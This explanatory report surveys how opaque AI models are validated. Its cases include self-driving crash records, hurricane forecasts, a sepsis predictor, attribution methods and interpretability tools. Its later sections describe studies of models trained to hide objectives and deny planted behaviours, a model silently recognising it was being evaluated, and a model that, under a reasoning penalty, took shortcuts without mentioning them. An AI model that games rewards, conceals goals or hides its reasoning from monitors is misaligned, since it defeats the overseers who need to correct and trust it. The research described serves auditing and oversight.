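The comparison covers only surface streets in cities that get hardly any snow, and Waymo has few freeway miles, so the record is not evidence of how its cars perform on freeways or in snowy winters. The human figures include drunk drivers and people in old cars, and a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo's cars can also request help from remote staff in unusual situations, so the record reflects the performance of the cars and their support staff together.

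Waymo's software has changed many times during the 271.3 million miles. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that testing supports a reliability claim about a version of the software only if it was done on that version. It adds that reusing data from earlier versions is probably infeasible for machine-learned parts, because nobody can explain how the new version behaves differently. Waymo pools its releases because splitting the miles would leave too few for each. The pooled rate is an average over past versions, weighted toward recent ones because the fleet has grown, so a fault in a new release would hardly change it at first.

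Waymo uses a separate set of tests and acceptance criteria to decide whether each release is ready, and treats the crash record as a later check on that process. This is sensible, because the record is good evidence that Waymo's way of choosing releases has worked so far, but weaker evidence about any particular release.

The total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles but does not meet their test, which requires one unchanging system to drive that distance on all kinds of roads without a death. Waymo does not publish deaths as a separate category and considers the miles too few for a statistically meaningful comparison. Human drivers would cause about three deaths over this distance at the 2013 national rate, so a fleet with one or none might just have been lucky. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes causing serious injury or death, compared with 58 for human drivers, and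 that difference is far too large to be luck.

### The insurers' institute study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison in July 2026. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, over about 50 million driverless miles. The crash reports date from 2021 to 2024.

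The institute also had to account for unreported human crashes. Its researchers removed from the self-driving companies' reports any crash that an ordinary person would probably not have reported to the police, rather than raising the human figures. Some reports described incidents as slight as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. The researchers read the descriptions and kept every crash in which an airbag deployed, for example, but removed those in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. Only 22 per cent of the 736 crashes remained, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars driving without a human.

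The results differed between cities:

| City | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher |

Waymo began limited operation in Austin only in 2024, and the sample there was small, so the 4 per cent figure is not evidence that the cars are worse there. In Waymo's later figures for Austin, injury crashes are 84 per cent below the human rate. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 4 per cent figure covers all crashes that people would report, not only those with injuries.

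The institute's analysis is independent, but it relies partly on data from Waymo, which filed its own crash reports and volunteered its mileage. Other companies do not disclose their driverless miles, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. In the underlying study, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) also warn that reading every crash description by hand will become unsustainable as fleets grow. The institute's president does not think the current reporting system is good enough to monitor a large expansion.

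### Reusing a record after conditions change

A company whose vehicles have driven safely all winter might reasonably want to use that record as evidence that they will be safe in summer. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much the record should count in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*. In their example, an assessor is 80 per cent confident that the chance of failure per driving scenario is at most one in 10,000 in each season, and 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. They then draw the least favourable conclusion that these judgements allow.

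After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be 84.4 per cent confident that the summer failure rate is at most one in 1,000. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises this to 89.9 per cent, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. A longer winter record would add little, because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is no worse than winter. The method assumes that the software stays the same, and extending it to software updates is left to future work.

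Doubts about independence also limit what a clean record can show. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that if an assessor suspects the trials are correlated, a longer run without failures eventually reduces confidence in the system, while a few isolated failures can allow confidence to keep growing. A thousand successes on the same empty road may amount to one success repeated, and the assessor cannot tell from a clean record whether this has happened. Occasional failures, each followed by a return to normal, suggest that the trials do vary.

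A record should also show what kind of failure occurred. If a safety monitor in a car gets four of 50,000 decisions wrong, it matters a great deal whether the monitor braked needlessly or missed a hazard. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that if the log omits this detail, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

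### Hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasters can check an opaque model far more often than carmakers can. A forecast gives a storm's position up to five days ahead, so forecasters can compare it with the storm's actual position within five days. Traditional models calculate that position from the physics of the atmosphere. Google DeepMind's model learned to predict it from past weather, and the meteorologist Michael Lowry says in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that forecasters do not know why it gets a forecast right or wrong.

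WLRN's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026) reports that the US National Hurricane Center tested AI models before relying on them. The centre began using them in operations in June 2025. It measures a model's skill against a benchmark based on the storm's current motion and the usual behaviour of past storms, which any useful model should beat. According to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), DeepMind's model had the most accurate track forecasts of the 2025 Atlantic season by this measure, and the centre's official forecast came second. James Franklin, who used to head a branch of the centre, found that the model also forecast storm strength most accurately over the whole season, though not for every storm.

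DeepMind's hurricane model did well again in 2026. In September, Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported that it was more accurate than the official track forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. In early October, conventional models initially predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would head for the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore. Google DeepMind (2026) reports an average gain of about a day of lead time, with three-day forecasts as accurate as earlier models' two-day ones.

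Isaias is one case, and Freedman (2025) reports in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* that Wallace Hogsett of the hurricane centre gives more weight to results over a season. Successive forecasts of the same storm often share an error, so a season with a dozen storms is closer to a dozen independent trials than to hundreds. Two seasons in two oceans are still a substantial record, and it includes Hurricane Melissa in 2025, one of the strongest Atlantic storms ever measured. About three days before landfall, the model gave forecasters unusual confidence that Melissa would strengthen rapidly.

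The centre's forecasters still make its forecasts, but in 2026 the centre added the model to some of the multi-model blends they consult. The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* quotes the centre's Dan Brown as warning that individual models can "wildly flip" their projections from one run to the next. When two runs contradict each other, a model's good average accuracy gives a forecaster little help in deciding which to believe.

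### A sepsis model in hospitals

Hospitals widely adopted one opaque model before outsiders had checked its record. Epic, which sells software for patient records, offered a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and alerted staff when the risk was high. Early treatment of sepsis saves lives. Hundreds of US hospitals used the model, although Epic kept its details secret.

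*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the study found 0.63. At the alert threshold studied, the model missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis while flagging 18 per cent of all patients. Only 12 per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis. Epic objected that hospitals needed to tune the model first. Changing the threshold could have reduced either missed cases or false alarms while increasing the other, but it could not have changed the AUC, which covers every threshold.

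A model's measured performance also depends on when its predictions are made. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) tested the model again at the same university. Its AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and close to chance when the study also excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis. Some of the model's apparent performance had therefore come from the doctors' own actions.

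In 2022, the news site STAT reported that Epic was overhauling the model. The new version used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and relied less on antibiotic orders, which doctors often place because they already suspect sepsis. Epic also recommended training the model on each hospital's own patient data before use. That should reduce the mismatch that Wong and colleagues found, but it also means two hospitals may run different models under the same name. A good result at one hospital is then weaker evidence about the other, so each needs its own record.

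### Monitoring for drift

Drift is distribution shift that develops while a model is in use. The mix of applicants can change, for instance when the bank starts advertising to students. The relationship between the inputs and the outcome can also change, as when a recession makes people with the same income and debts more likely to default.

The bank can detect a change in applicants immediately, because it does not have to wait for any loans to be repaid. Many banks use the population stability index. They divide an input into bands and calculate

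PSI = Σ (*aᵢ* − *eᵢ*) ln(*aᵢ* / *eᵢ*),

where *eᵢ* is the share of cases in band *i* in the training data and *aᵢ* is the share now. Suppose 30 per cent of past borrowers earned less than 30,000 a year, but 50 per cent of this month's applicants do. With two bands, the index is 0.20 × ln(0.50/0.30) − 0.20 × ln(0.50/0.70), or about 0.17. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.1 deserves attention and anything above 0.25 is a major change.

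The bank needs loan outcomes to tell whether the model is still accurate. The index alone can't show this, because it may be high while the model still handles low earners well, and it may stay low when a recession raises defaults before changing anything on the application form. If the bank approves 4,000 loans with an average estimated risk of 5 per cent, it should expect about 200 defaults, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 28. If there are 260 defaults, the model is clearly underestimating the risk. The bank may not learn this until two years after making the loans, so it also watches for earlier signs such as missed first payments.

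Frequent checks produce false alarms. If each monthly check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the bank has a 71 per cent chance of at least one in two years even if nothing changes. Stricter thresholds reduce the false alarms but delay the detection of real drift.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

A forecast doesn't change a hurricane's path, but a model's sepsis alert can change what happens to a patient. The patient may get antibiotics because of the alert and never develop sepsis, so the hospital's record doesn't show what would have happened without the alert.

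Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. The staff respond quickly and prevent 40 of these cases. The record then shows sepsis in only 20 of the 100 flagged patients. Each prevented case looks like a false alarm, so the alerts seem to be right 20 per cent of the time instead of 60.

Retraining on this record could make the model dangerous. The new model might learn that patients with those symptoms rarely develop sepsis, and stop flagging them. Future patients would then miss the early treatment that had kept earlier ones well.

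The distortion can also go the other way. If an alert prompts doctors to order more tests, they will find mild cases of sepsis among flagged patients that they would have missed in unflagged patients. The model then appears better at detecting sepsis than it is.

Developers of self-driving cars have the same difficulty. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after a car brakes does not necessarily show that braking was needed. Engineers can replay the situation in simulation without the braking, but the result depends on how well the simulation predicts what other road users would have done.

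Before launch, a hospital can avoid the distortion by recording the model's predictions without showing them to staff. This measures accuracy under existing care, but not whether the alerts help patients. To test that, the hospital can switch on the alerts in randomly chosen wards and compare patient outcomes with those in the other wards. Once the alerts are standard, withholding them from some wards becomes harder to justify, especially if they seem to work.

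When the bank refuses an applicant, it cannot find out whether that person would have repaid the loan, so even a long record of use will not fill this gap. The bank could approve a small random share of the applicants whom the network would refuse and see whether they repay. It would lose money on some of these loans, and some of the borrowers would end up with debts they could not repay.

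## Explanations and inspection of a model's inside

The bank could have a good test score, a proof of the income clause and years of clean records, and still not know whether its network scores applicants on their ability to repay or on a shortcut such as the branch code. It can investigate this in two ways. Post hoc explanation methods estimate how much each input contributed to an output, often just by querying the model. Inspection examines the numbers the model computes while producing an output. Both can give convincing but wrong accounts, so researchers have tested them on models whose faults they already knew.

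### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

LIME and Shapley values are two widely used ways of explaining a single prediction. Each gives every input a number, called its attribution, for how far it moved the output. Suppose a very simple loan model looks only at whether an applicant's income is low and whether the applicant's debts are high:

| Income | Debts | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 0.04 |
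| Low | Normal | 0.06 |
| Normal | High | 0.10 |
| Low | High | 0.20 |

An applicant with a low income and high debts gets an estimate of 0.20, and the bank refuses the loan. The estimate is 0.16 higher than it would be for someone with a normal income and normal debts. An explanation has to divide that 0.16 between the low income and the high debts.

Shapley values come from a method that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. The calculation starts with the normal applicant and changes one fact at a time. If income changes first, it adds 0.02, and the debts then add 0.14. If the debts change first, they add 0.06, and income then adds 0.10. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.06 for income and 0.10 for debts, which add up to the total change of 0.16.

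For a model with *p* inputs, the Shapley value of input *j* is

φⱼ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*p* − |*S*| − 1)! / *p*! ] · [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*) ].

The sum runs over every group *S* of inputs that leaves out *j*. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the others have reference values. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *j*. SHAP, the best-known software for this, usually averages over many reference cases instead of using one normal applicant. The loan network's twelve inputs form 4,096 groups, few enough for a computer to evaluate them all. For models with hundreds of inputs, programs have to sample the groups or make use of the model's structure.

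LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), fits a simple surrogate around the one case. It makes altered copies of the application, runs the model on each, gives more weight to copies closer to the original, and finds the weighted sum of the inputs that best matches the model's outputs. In the example, suppose each altered fact divides a copy's weight by three. The original has weight 1, the two copies with one change have weight 1/3 each, and the copy with both changes has weight 1/9. The best fit gives income a coefficient of 0.08 and debts 0.12. If each change divides the weight by nine instead, the coefficients for the same model are 0.092 and 0.132. The user chooses how fast the weights fall, and there is often no obvious right choice.

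The applicant probably wants to know what to change. A normal income would lower the estimate by 0.10, even though the Shapley value for income is only 0.06. Low income matters more to this model when debts are also high, and one number per input cannot capture that.

### Explanations of models with known faults

The paper that introduced LIME also reported an encouraging experiment. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME explanations, which marked the parts of each picture that most influenced the prediction, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

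Snow is a visible shortcut, and anyone who sees it marked can guess what went wrong. Later tests were harder. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) studied maps that highlight the pixels supposedly most important to an image classifier. They replaced the classifier's trained weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output. This destroys what the classifier has learned, so a map that reflects its learning should change completely. Some methods passed, but the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed after the upper layers were randomised.

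The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without any trained model. A doctor who saw the outline of a lung highlighted might take it as a sign that the classifier was relying on the right part of the image, although a classifier with random upper layers would have produced nearly the same map.

Passing this test is only a minimum requirement. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted shortcuts in images, such as a small tag or a blurred background, and confirmed that the trained models relied on them. The three kinds of explanation they tested were ineffective at revealing the shortcut to somebody who did not already know what it was, especially when it was the blur, which has no particular location to highlight. Some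 methods also pointed to a shortcut in models that did not use it.

In an earlier experiment, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues asked people to judge image classifiers, some of which had defects. The participants saw both the predicted labels and the explanations but relied mainly on whether the labels looked right. Their judgements were therefore close to those they could have made from a few test cases.

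The loan network is easier to check than an X-ray classifier in one respect, because its inputs have names. If the branch code has large attributions, the bank will probably notice. It would be harder to spot that a postcode is standing in for the branch, because a postcode can also be a legitimate sign of local unemployment.

### An impossibility theorem

Better software will not remove all these problems. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a limit on every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output. It is linear if the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of the attributions for each. Shapley values and integrated gradients, another popular method, have both properties.

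Suppose a model uses only income, estimates a risk of 0.20 for an applicant who earns 30,000, and has an average estimate of 0.10 over the reference applicants. Completeness then requires the attribution for income to be +0.10. As income rises above 30,000, this model's estimate falls. A second model has the same estimate at 30,000 and the same average, but its estimate rises until income reaches 33,000 and only then starts to fall. The attribution is +0.10 for both models, so the bank cannot tell from it whether a small pay rise would lower this applicant's estimated risk.

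Bilodeau and colleagues show that methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at questions like this one if the class of models is flexible enough to contain such pairs, as most classes of neural network are. The same holds for some ways of asking whether a model relies on a shortcut. The theorem does not apply to LIME, because LIME is not complete (its two attributions in the example, 0.08 and 0.12, add up to 0.20), but that does not make LIME reliable.

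The theorem concerns what a method can guarantee across a whole class of models. It does not show that attributions are usually misleading, and they may not mislead for a network whose estimates change smoothly and in one direction. The bank would have to establish that its network behaves this way, most obviously by querying it at incomes of 31,000, 32,000 and so on. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that, once someone has stated exactly what they want to know, querying the model directly can work better than an elaborate attribution method, which supports using the metamorphic income test.

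### Turning explanations into predictors

A validator can measure how much an explanation conveys about a model. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) starts from the idea that a good description of how a model uses its inputs should let someone predict its outputs.

Their simplest case is the partial dependence plot. The bank sets every applicant's income to 30,000, leaves the other inputs alone and averages the network's estimates. It repeats this for other incomes and draws a curve. Once the bank has a curve for each of the twelve inputs, it can estimate the network's output for a new applicant by reading off the twelve effects and adding them to the average. Selbæk and Hammer also turn SHAP and LIME attributions into curves, by averaging the attributions of cases with similar values. They fit only one constant to the model, so the accuracy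 of the sum reflects the explanation.

The study proves that if the inputs are independent of each other, the sum of the partial dependence curves summarises the model as well as any sum of separate curves can. Real inputs are seldom independent. Setting everyone's income to 10,000, for example, creates applicants with tiny incomes and enormous mortgages, and the curve then depends on the network's predictions for combinations that almost never occur. A quick check is to rescale the curves to fit the model as closely as possible and see how much the fit improves. For neural networks on simulated data, rescaling improved the fit by at most 0.3 per cent when the inputs were independent and by 59 per cent when their correlation was 0.85.

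Across 13 real datasets and four kinds of opaque model, the SHAP curves reproduced the models' outputs best, with an average R² of 0.80. Partial dependence reached 0.70 and LIME 0.54. LIME's curves were mostly too flat, and rescaling them raised its average R² to 0.76. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each curve, every method did worse than always guessing the model's average output, so the scores depend on the content of the explanations.

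They also compared the predictors with the true outcomes:

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Opaque models, average of four kinds | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted directly to the data | 0.900 |
| Sum of SHAP curves | 0.895 |
| Sum of partial dependence curves | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Sum of LIME curves | 0.845 |

The additive model is a sum of separate curves, one per input, so a person can read all of it. Selbæk and Hammer think these results lean in favour of explaining opaque models. Choosing the additive model lowers AUC by 0.017. Keeping the opaque model and inspecting its SHAP curves avoids this loss, and the curves carry almost as much information about the outcome as the additive model does (0.895 against 0.900). Selbæk and Hammer add that their numbers cannot settle the debate, which also involves people's ability to audit and contest decisions.

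The weak point in this argument, for a validator, is the gap between the explanation and the opaque model. An R² of 0.80 means the explanation misses a fifth of the variation in the model's outputs. Part of that fifth comes from combinations of inputs, such as the extra risk when low income occurs with high debts, which separate curves cannot show. If the model treats a small group badly, like the older women farmers in Liu and Yang's simulated records, the fault may lie entirely in the missing fifth and barely affect the AUC. The additive model has no such gap because its curves are the model. Rudin objects to explaining opaque models partly for this reason.

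The averages also leave out a bad failure. The partial dependence curves for one model were so far wrong that they dominated every average that included them, and they would have badly misled a bank using that model. Selbæk and Hammer removed that model's dataset for distorting the averages, and they acknowledge that this removed real evidence of when explanations break down.

In the same study, Selbæk and Hammer tested measures that other researchers use to grade explanations. They damaged explanations by known amounts and checked whether each measure gave the intact version a better score. Faithfulness correlation did so 98 per cent of the time, and their own measure 97 per cent. Infidelity usually gave a shuffled explanation a better score than the intact one. Two measures that reward explanations for concentrating on few inputs gave the damaged version a better score about two-thirds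 of the time. A high score on a published measure is therefore not enough to show that an explanation is accurate.

Explanation software also needs testing. The standard LIME program stores its results twice, once with the signs reversed, and Selbæk and Hammer found that for some models the obvious way to read them reverses the sign of every explanation. They now check for this with a model whose output is known to rise with one input. LIME must give that input a positive number, and a bank could run the same check in an afternoon.

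### Methods for looking inside

Inspection avoids some of the limits of queries because it examines the model's internal calculations. When the loan network processes an application, each of its 400 neurons outputs a number, called its activation. A large language model computes far more activations for every token of text. Anyone who has the weights can read the activations, but it is hard to work out what they represent.

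A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. For example, researchers might collect the activations for a thousand true statements and a thousand false ones, then train the probe to tell them apart. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a very simple version, in which averaging the activations for many texts about cats gives a direction that represents cats. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that work with probes flourished between 2016 and 2019 and catalogued a great deal of information in models' activations.

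A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model's activations, but not that the model uses it. The bank could probably train a probe to recover the branch code from its network's activations, because the branch code is one of the inputs. To find out whether the network uses the branch code, the bank has to alter the part of the activations that carries it and see whether the risk estimate changes.

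A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to convert a model's *N* activations into a longer list of *M* numbers, called features, and then reconstruct the original activations from them. Only a few features may be nonzero at once. Because each feature is rarely active, researchers can look at the texts that activate it and try to name it, so they do not need a list of properties in advance. In earlier work, they found features for cities, flattery and errors in computer code.

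The names given to an autoencoder's features may hold only for the kind of text it was trained on. Lee and colleagues describe a feature for refusing requests, found in chat conversations, that did not carry over to ordinary web text in the same model. They also imagine a neuron in a translation program. If every man in the data is a doctor and every doctor is a man, nobody can tell whether the neuron represents "doctor" or "male", and only one reading would make the translations biased. They want researchers to state such interpretations in a form that new inputs could refute.

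Features are also numerous. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary results from its interpretability team, reports that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax. One experiment averaged the activations over a whole reply before training the autoencoder. In one example, a small language model had wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest ordinary features for that reply concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature was related to wrong answers in number puzzles. Another model, used as a judge, chose the averaged features as the better description of a reply 77 per cent of the time. However, the averaged features were less useful for picking out one reply from ten, with 74 per cent correct against 95 per cent for the ordinary features.

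Researchers use circuit tracing to study how features produce an answer. They train a more readable replacement for parts of the model, run a prompt through it, and draw a graph of which features contributed to which others and to the output. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) did this for a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph led from Dallas through features for Texas to Austin. Because the graph describes the replacement, the researchers also swapped the Texas features for California ones in the original model, and its answer changed to Sacramento. They reported satisfying graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

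The newest of these methods translates activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a written description that a person can read, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards them for accurate reconstruction.

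That reward does not directly require the description to be true or even readable. A description could contain a false detail that does not harm the reconstruction, and a reader would have no way to spot it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main examples with other methods. They found that descriptions became more informative during training and could reveal what the model had inferred from context, such as a user's occupation.

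They also used the method in Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In some tests the descriptions indicated that the model had recognised it was being evaluated, but its output didn't mention this, so behavioural tests could easily have missed it.

### A dispute about how readable neurons are

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons had seemed impossible to interpret. For example, one neuron in an image classifier responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts.

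*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire who had helped establish the older view, re-examined the original image classifier and attributes its messy last layer to a poor design and weak tools. In a better-designed model of the same size, trained on the same data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, if their positive and negative outputs are counted separately. A project that Cammarata started in 2023 had found only 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons interpretable.

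*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, explains that the cat and car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. It also reports objections from Chris Potts of Stanford University, who called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models.

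The two percentages can both be roughly right because they measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons that somebody can label, and says the exact share depends on where one draws the line between one job and two. Knowing what each neuron responds to is not enough to explain how millions of them combine to produce a decision. If Cammarata is right, though, researchers could study a model's own neurons without having to trust a second network that approximates them.

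Some teams have lowered their ambitions. During 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). The team now picks practical safety problems and measures its progress on them. According to Astral Codex Ten, one reason for the wider disappointment was that feature maps generally did no better than simpler methods at jobs such as detecting lies.

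### Auditing games

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) organised an auditing game in which human teams investigated a language model. They had trained the model to exploit the supposed errors of reward models, the programs that score answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents in which reward models have certain odd preferences, for example for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to cater to some of these preferences. The model also began catering to preferences that this second stage had left out, and further training taught it not to admit what it was doing.

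Four teams who did not know the model's hidden objective had three days to investigate. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their techniques included sparse autoencoders, adversarial prompts designed to expose the objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

Only one team lost, so this result is no more than suggestive. The winning teams had both the weights and the training data, so the game does not show which of the two helped them win, and documents that describe the hidden behaviour are a strong clue. In Liu and Yang's audits of small networks, the weights revealed little that queries could not, but someone investigating a language model has much more to search and may not know where to begin. A customer who rents a model from a vendor is usually in the losing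 team's position.

The result of a single game also depends on the players' skill. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with a language-model agent and gave it 56 models to investigate. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and tended to deny it. The agent did best with tools that only query the model, especially those that use a second language model to generate many varied prompts. Tools for looking inside the model sometimes helped, but several tools that had looked good when tested alone did not make the agent more successful, perhaps because it used them badly or could not tell which of their results mattered.

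Activation descriptions have done better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested agents on a benchmark that required them to investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents given the descriptions outperformed those using other methods and could succeed without the training data. This is an advance on the 2025 game, in which all the successful teams had the data.

A weakness of all these studies is that researchers planted the behaviours through training, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops by accident. AuditBench partly supports this concern, because success in finding the behaviours depended heavily on how they were planted. Behaviours taught through invented documents were easier to find than those taught through examples.

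### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which the loan network cannot do. If the bank's chatbot writes that it will recommend an expensive account because its instructions reward sales, anyone validating it can read that reason. The written reasoning is part of the process that produces the answer, because the model generates each new token from the text so far. But the model also calculates a great deal that it never writes down, and nothing guarantees that the written reasoning matches those calculations.

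In Anthropic's 2025 study, a Claude model correctly added 36 and 59. When asked how, it described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one. Its internal features, however, showed that one path had estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. The model gave its explanation after the answer, so the case is not direct evidence about reasoning written beforehand, but it shows how easily a model can produce a standard explanation that does not describe its own calculation.

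Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning too. A shortcut is a way to earn a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that passes the tests and does nothing else. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, which would have looked like progress to anyone who monitored only the text. However, signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

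If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training there were about 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from 11 to 46. Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This supports the view that the penalty caused the change, although the evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any released model. Google cites the finding as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

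Before relying on a model's written reasoning, a validator therefore has to ask how developers trained the model. It also helps to know whether the model can control what it writes in that reasoning. Cheng points out that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at this, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

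Even if no developer penalises written reasoning, it may become less useful as models do more of their work in their activations, where someone reading only the text cannot see it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

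This is one of the reasons Lindsey gives for a change in the work of Anthropic's interpretability team. For years the team mainly tried to explain fully how a network works in terms of interpretable components and their interactions, which has proved difficult. In December 2026 it announced that it now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within about six to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour not mentioned in a model's output and tracing the causes of past incidents.

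Tools that turn activations into text are central to this work, and Anthropic already uses them in monitors that run on its models in production. A monitor can be useful without explaining the whole model, as long as it flags suspicious cases for further investigation more often than reading the output would. Researchers can measure this with planted behaviours. Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, so a monitor that flags nothing is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

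## Interpretable models compared with opaque ones

Instead of trying to explain its network, the bank could replace it with a model that a loan officer can read. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much accuracy the bank would lose and whether reading the model would help anyone find its faults.

### Rudin's argument

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has made the best-known case for interpretable models. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues roughly as follows:

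1. An explanation that is not the model itself must sometimes be wrong about the model.
2. On tabular data (tables of named facts, like the bank's loan records), an interpretable model is often as accurate as an opaque one.
3. In high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment, a fault that nobody can see may do serious harm.
4. For such decisions, people should therefore use an interpretable model instead of explaining an opaque one.

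An explanation that was right about an opaque model in every case would compute everything the model computes, so it would be a readable version of the model and nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases, and the user does not know which ones. One that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong about one case in ten.

An explanation can also match a model's outputs while describing a different calculation. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a weighted sum to the scores of COMPAS, a secret program for predicting reoffending. The sum included race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so the fitted sum can use race to imitate a program that does not use it.

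This argument applies to explanations that stand in for the whole model. The result of a single metamorphic test can be exactly true of an opaque model, but the bank would need a huge number of such results to describe its network.

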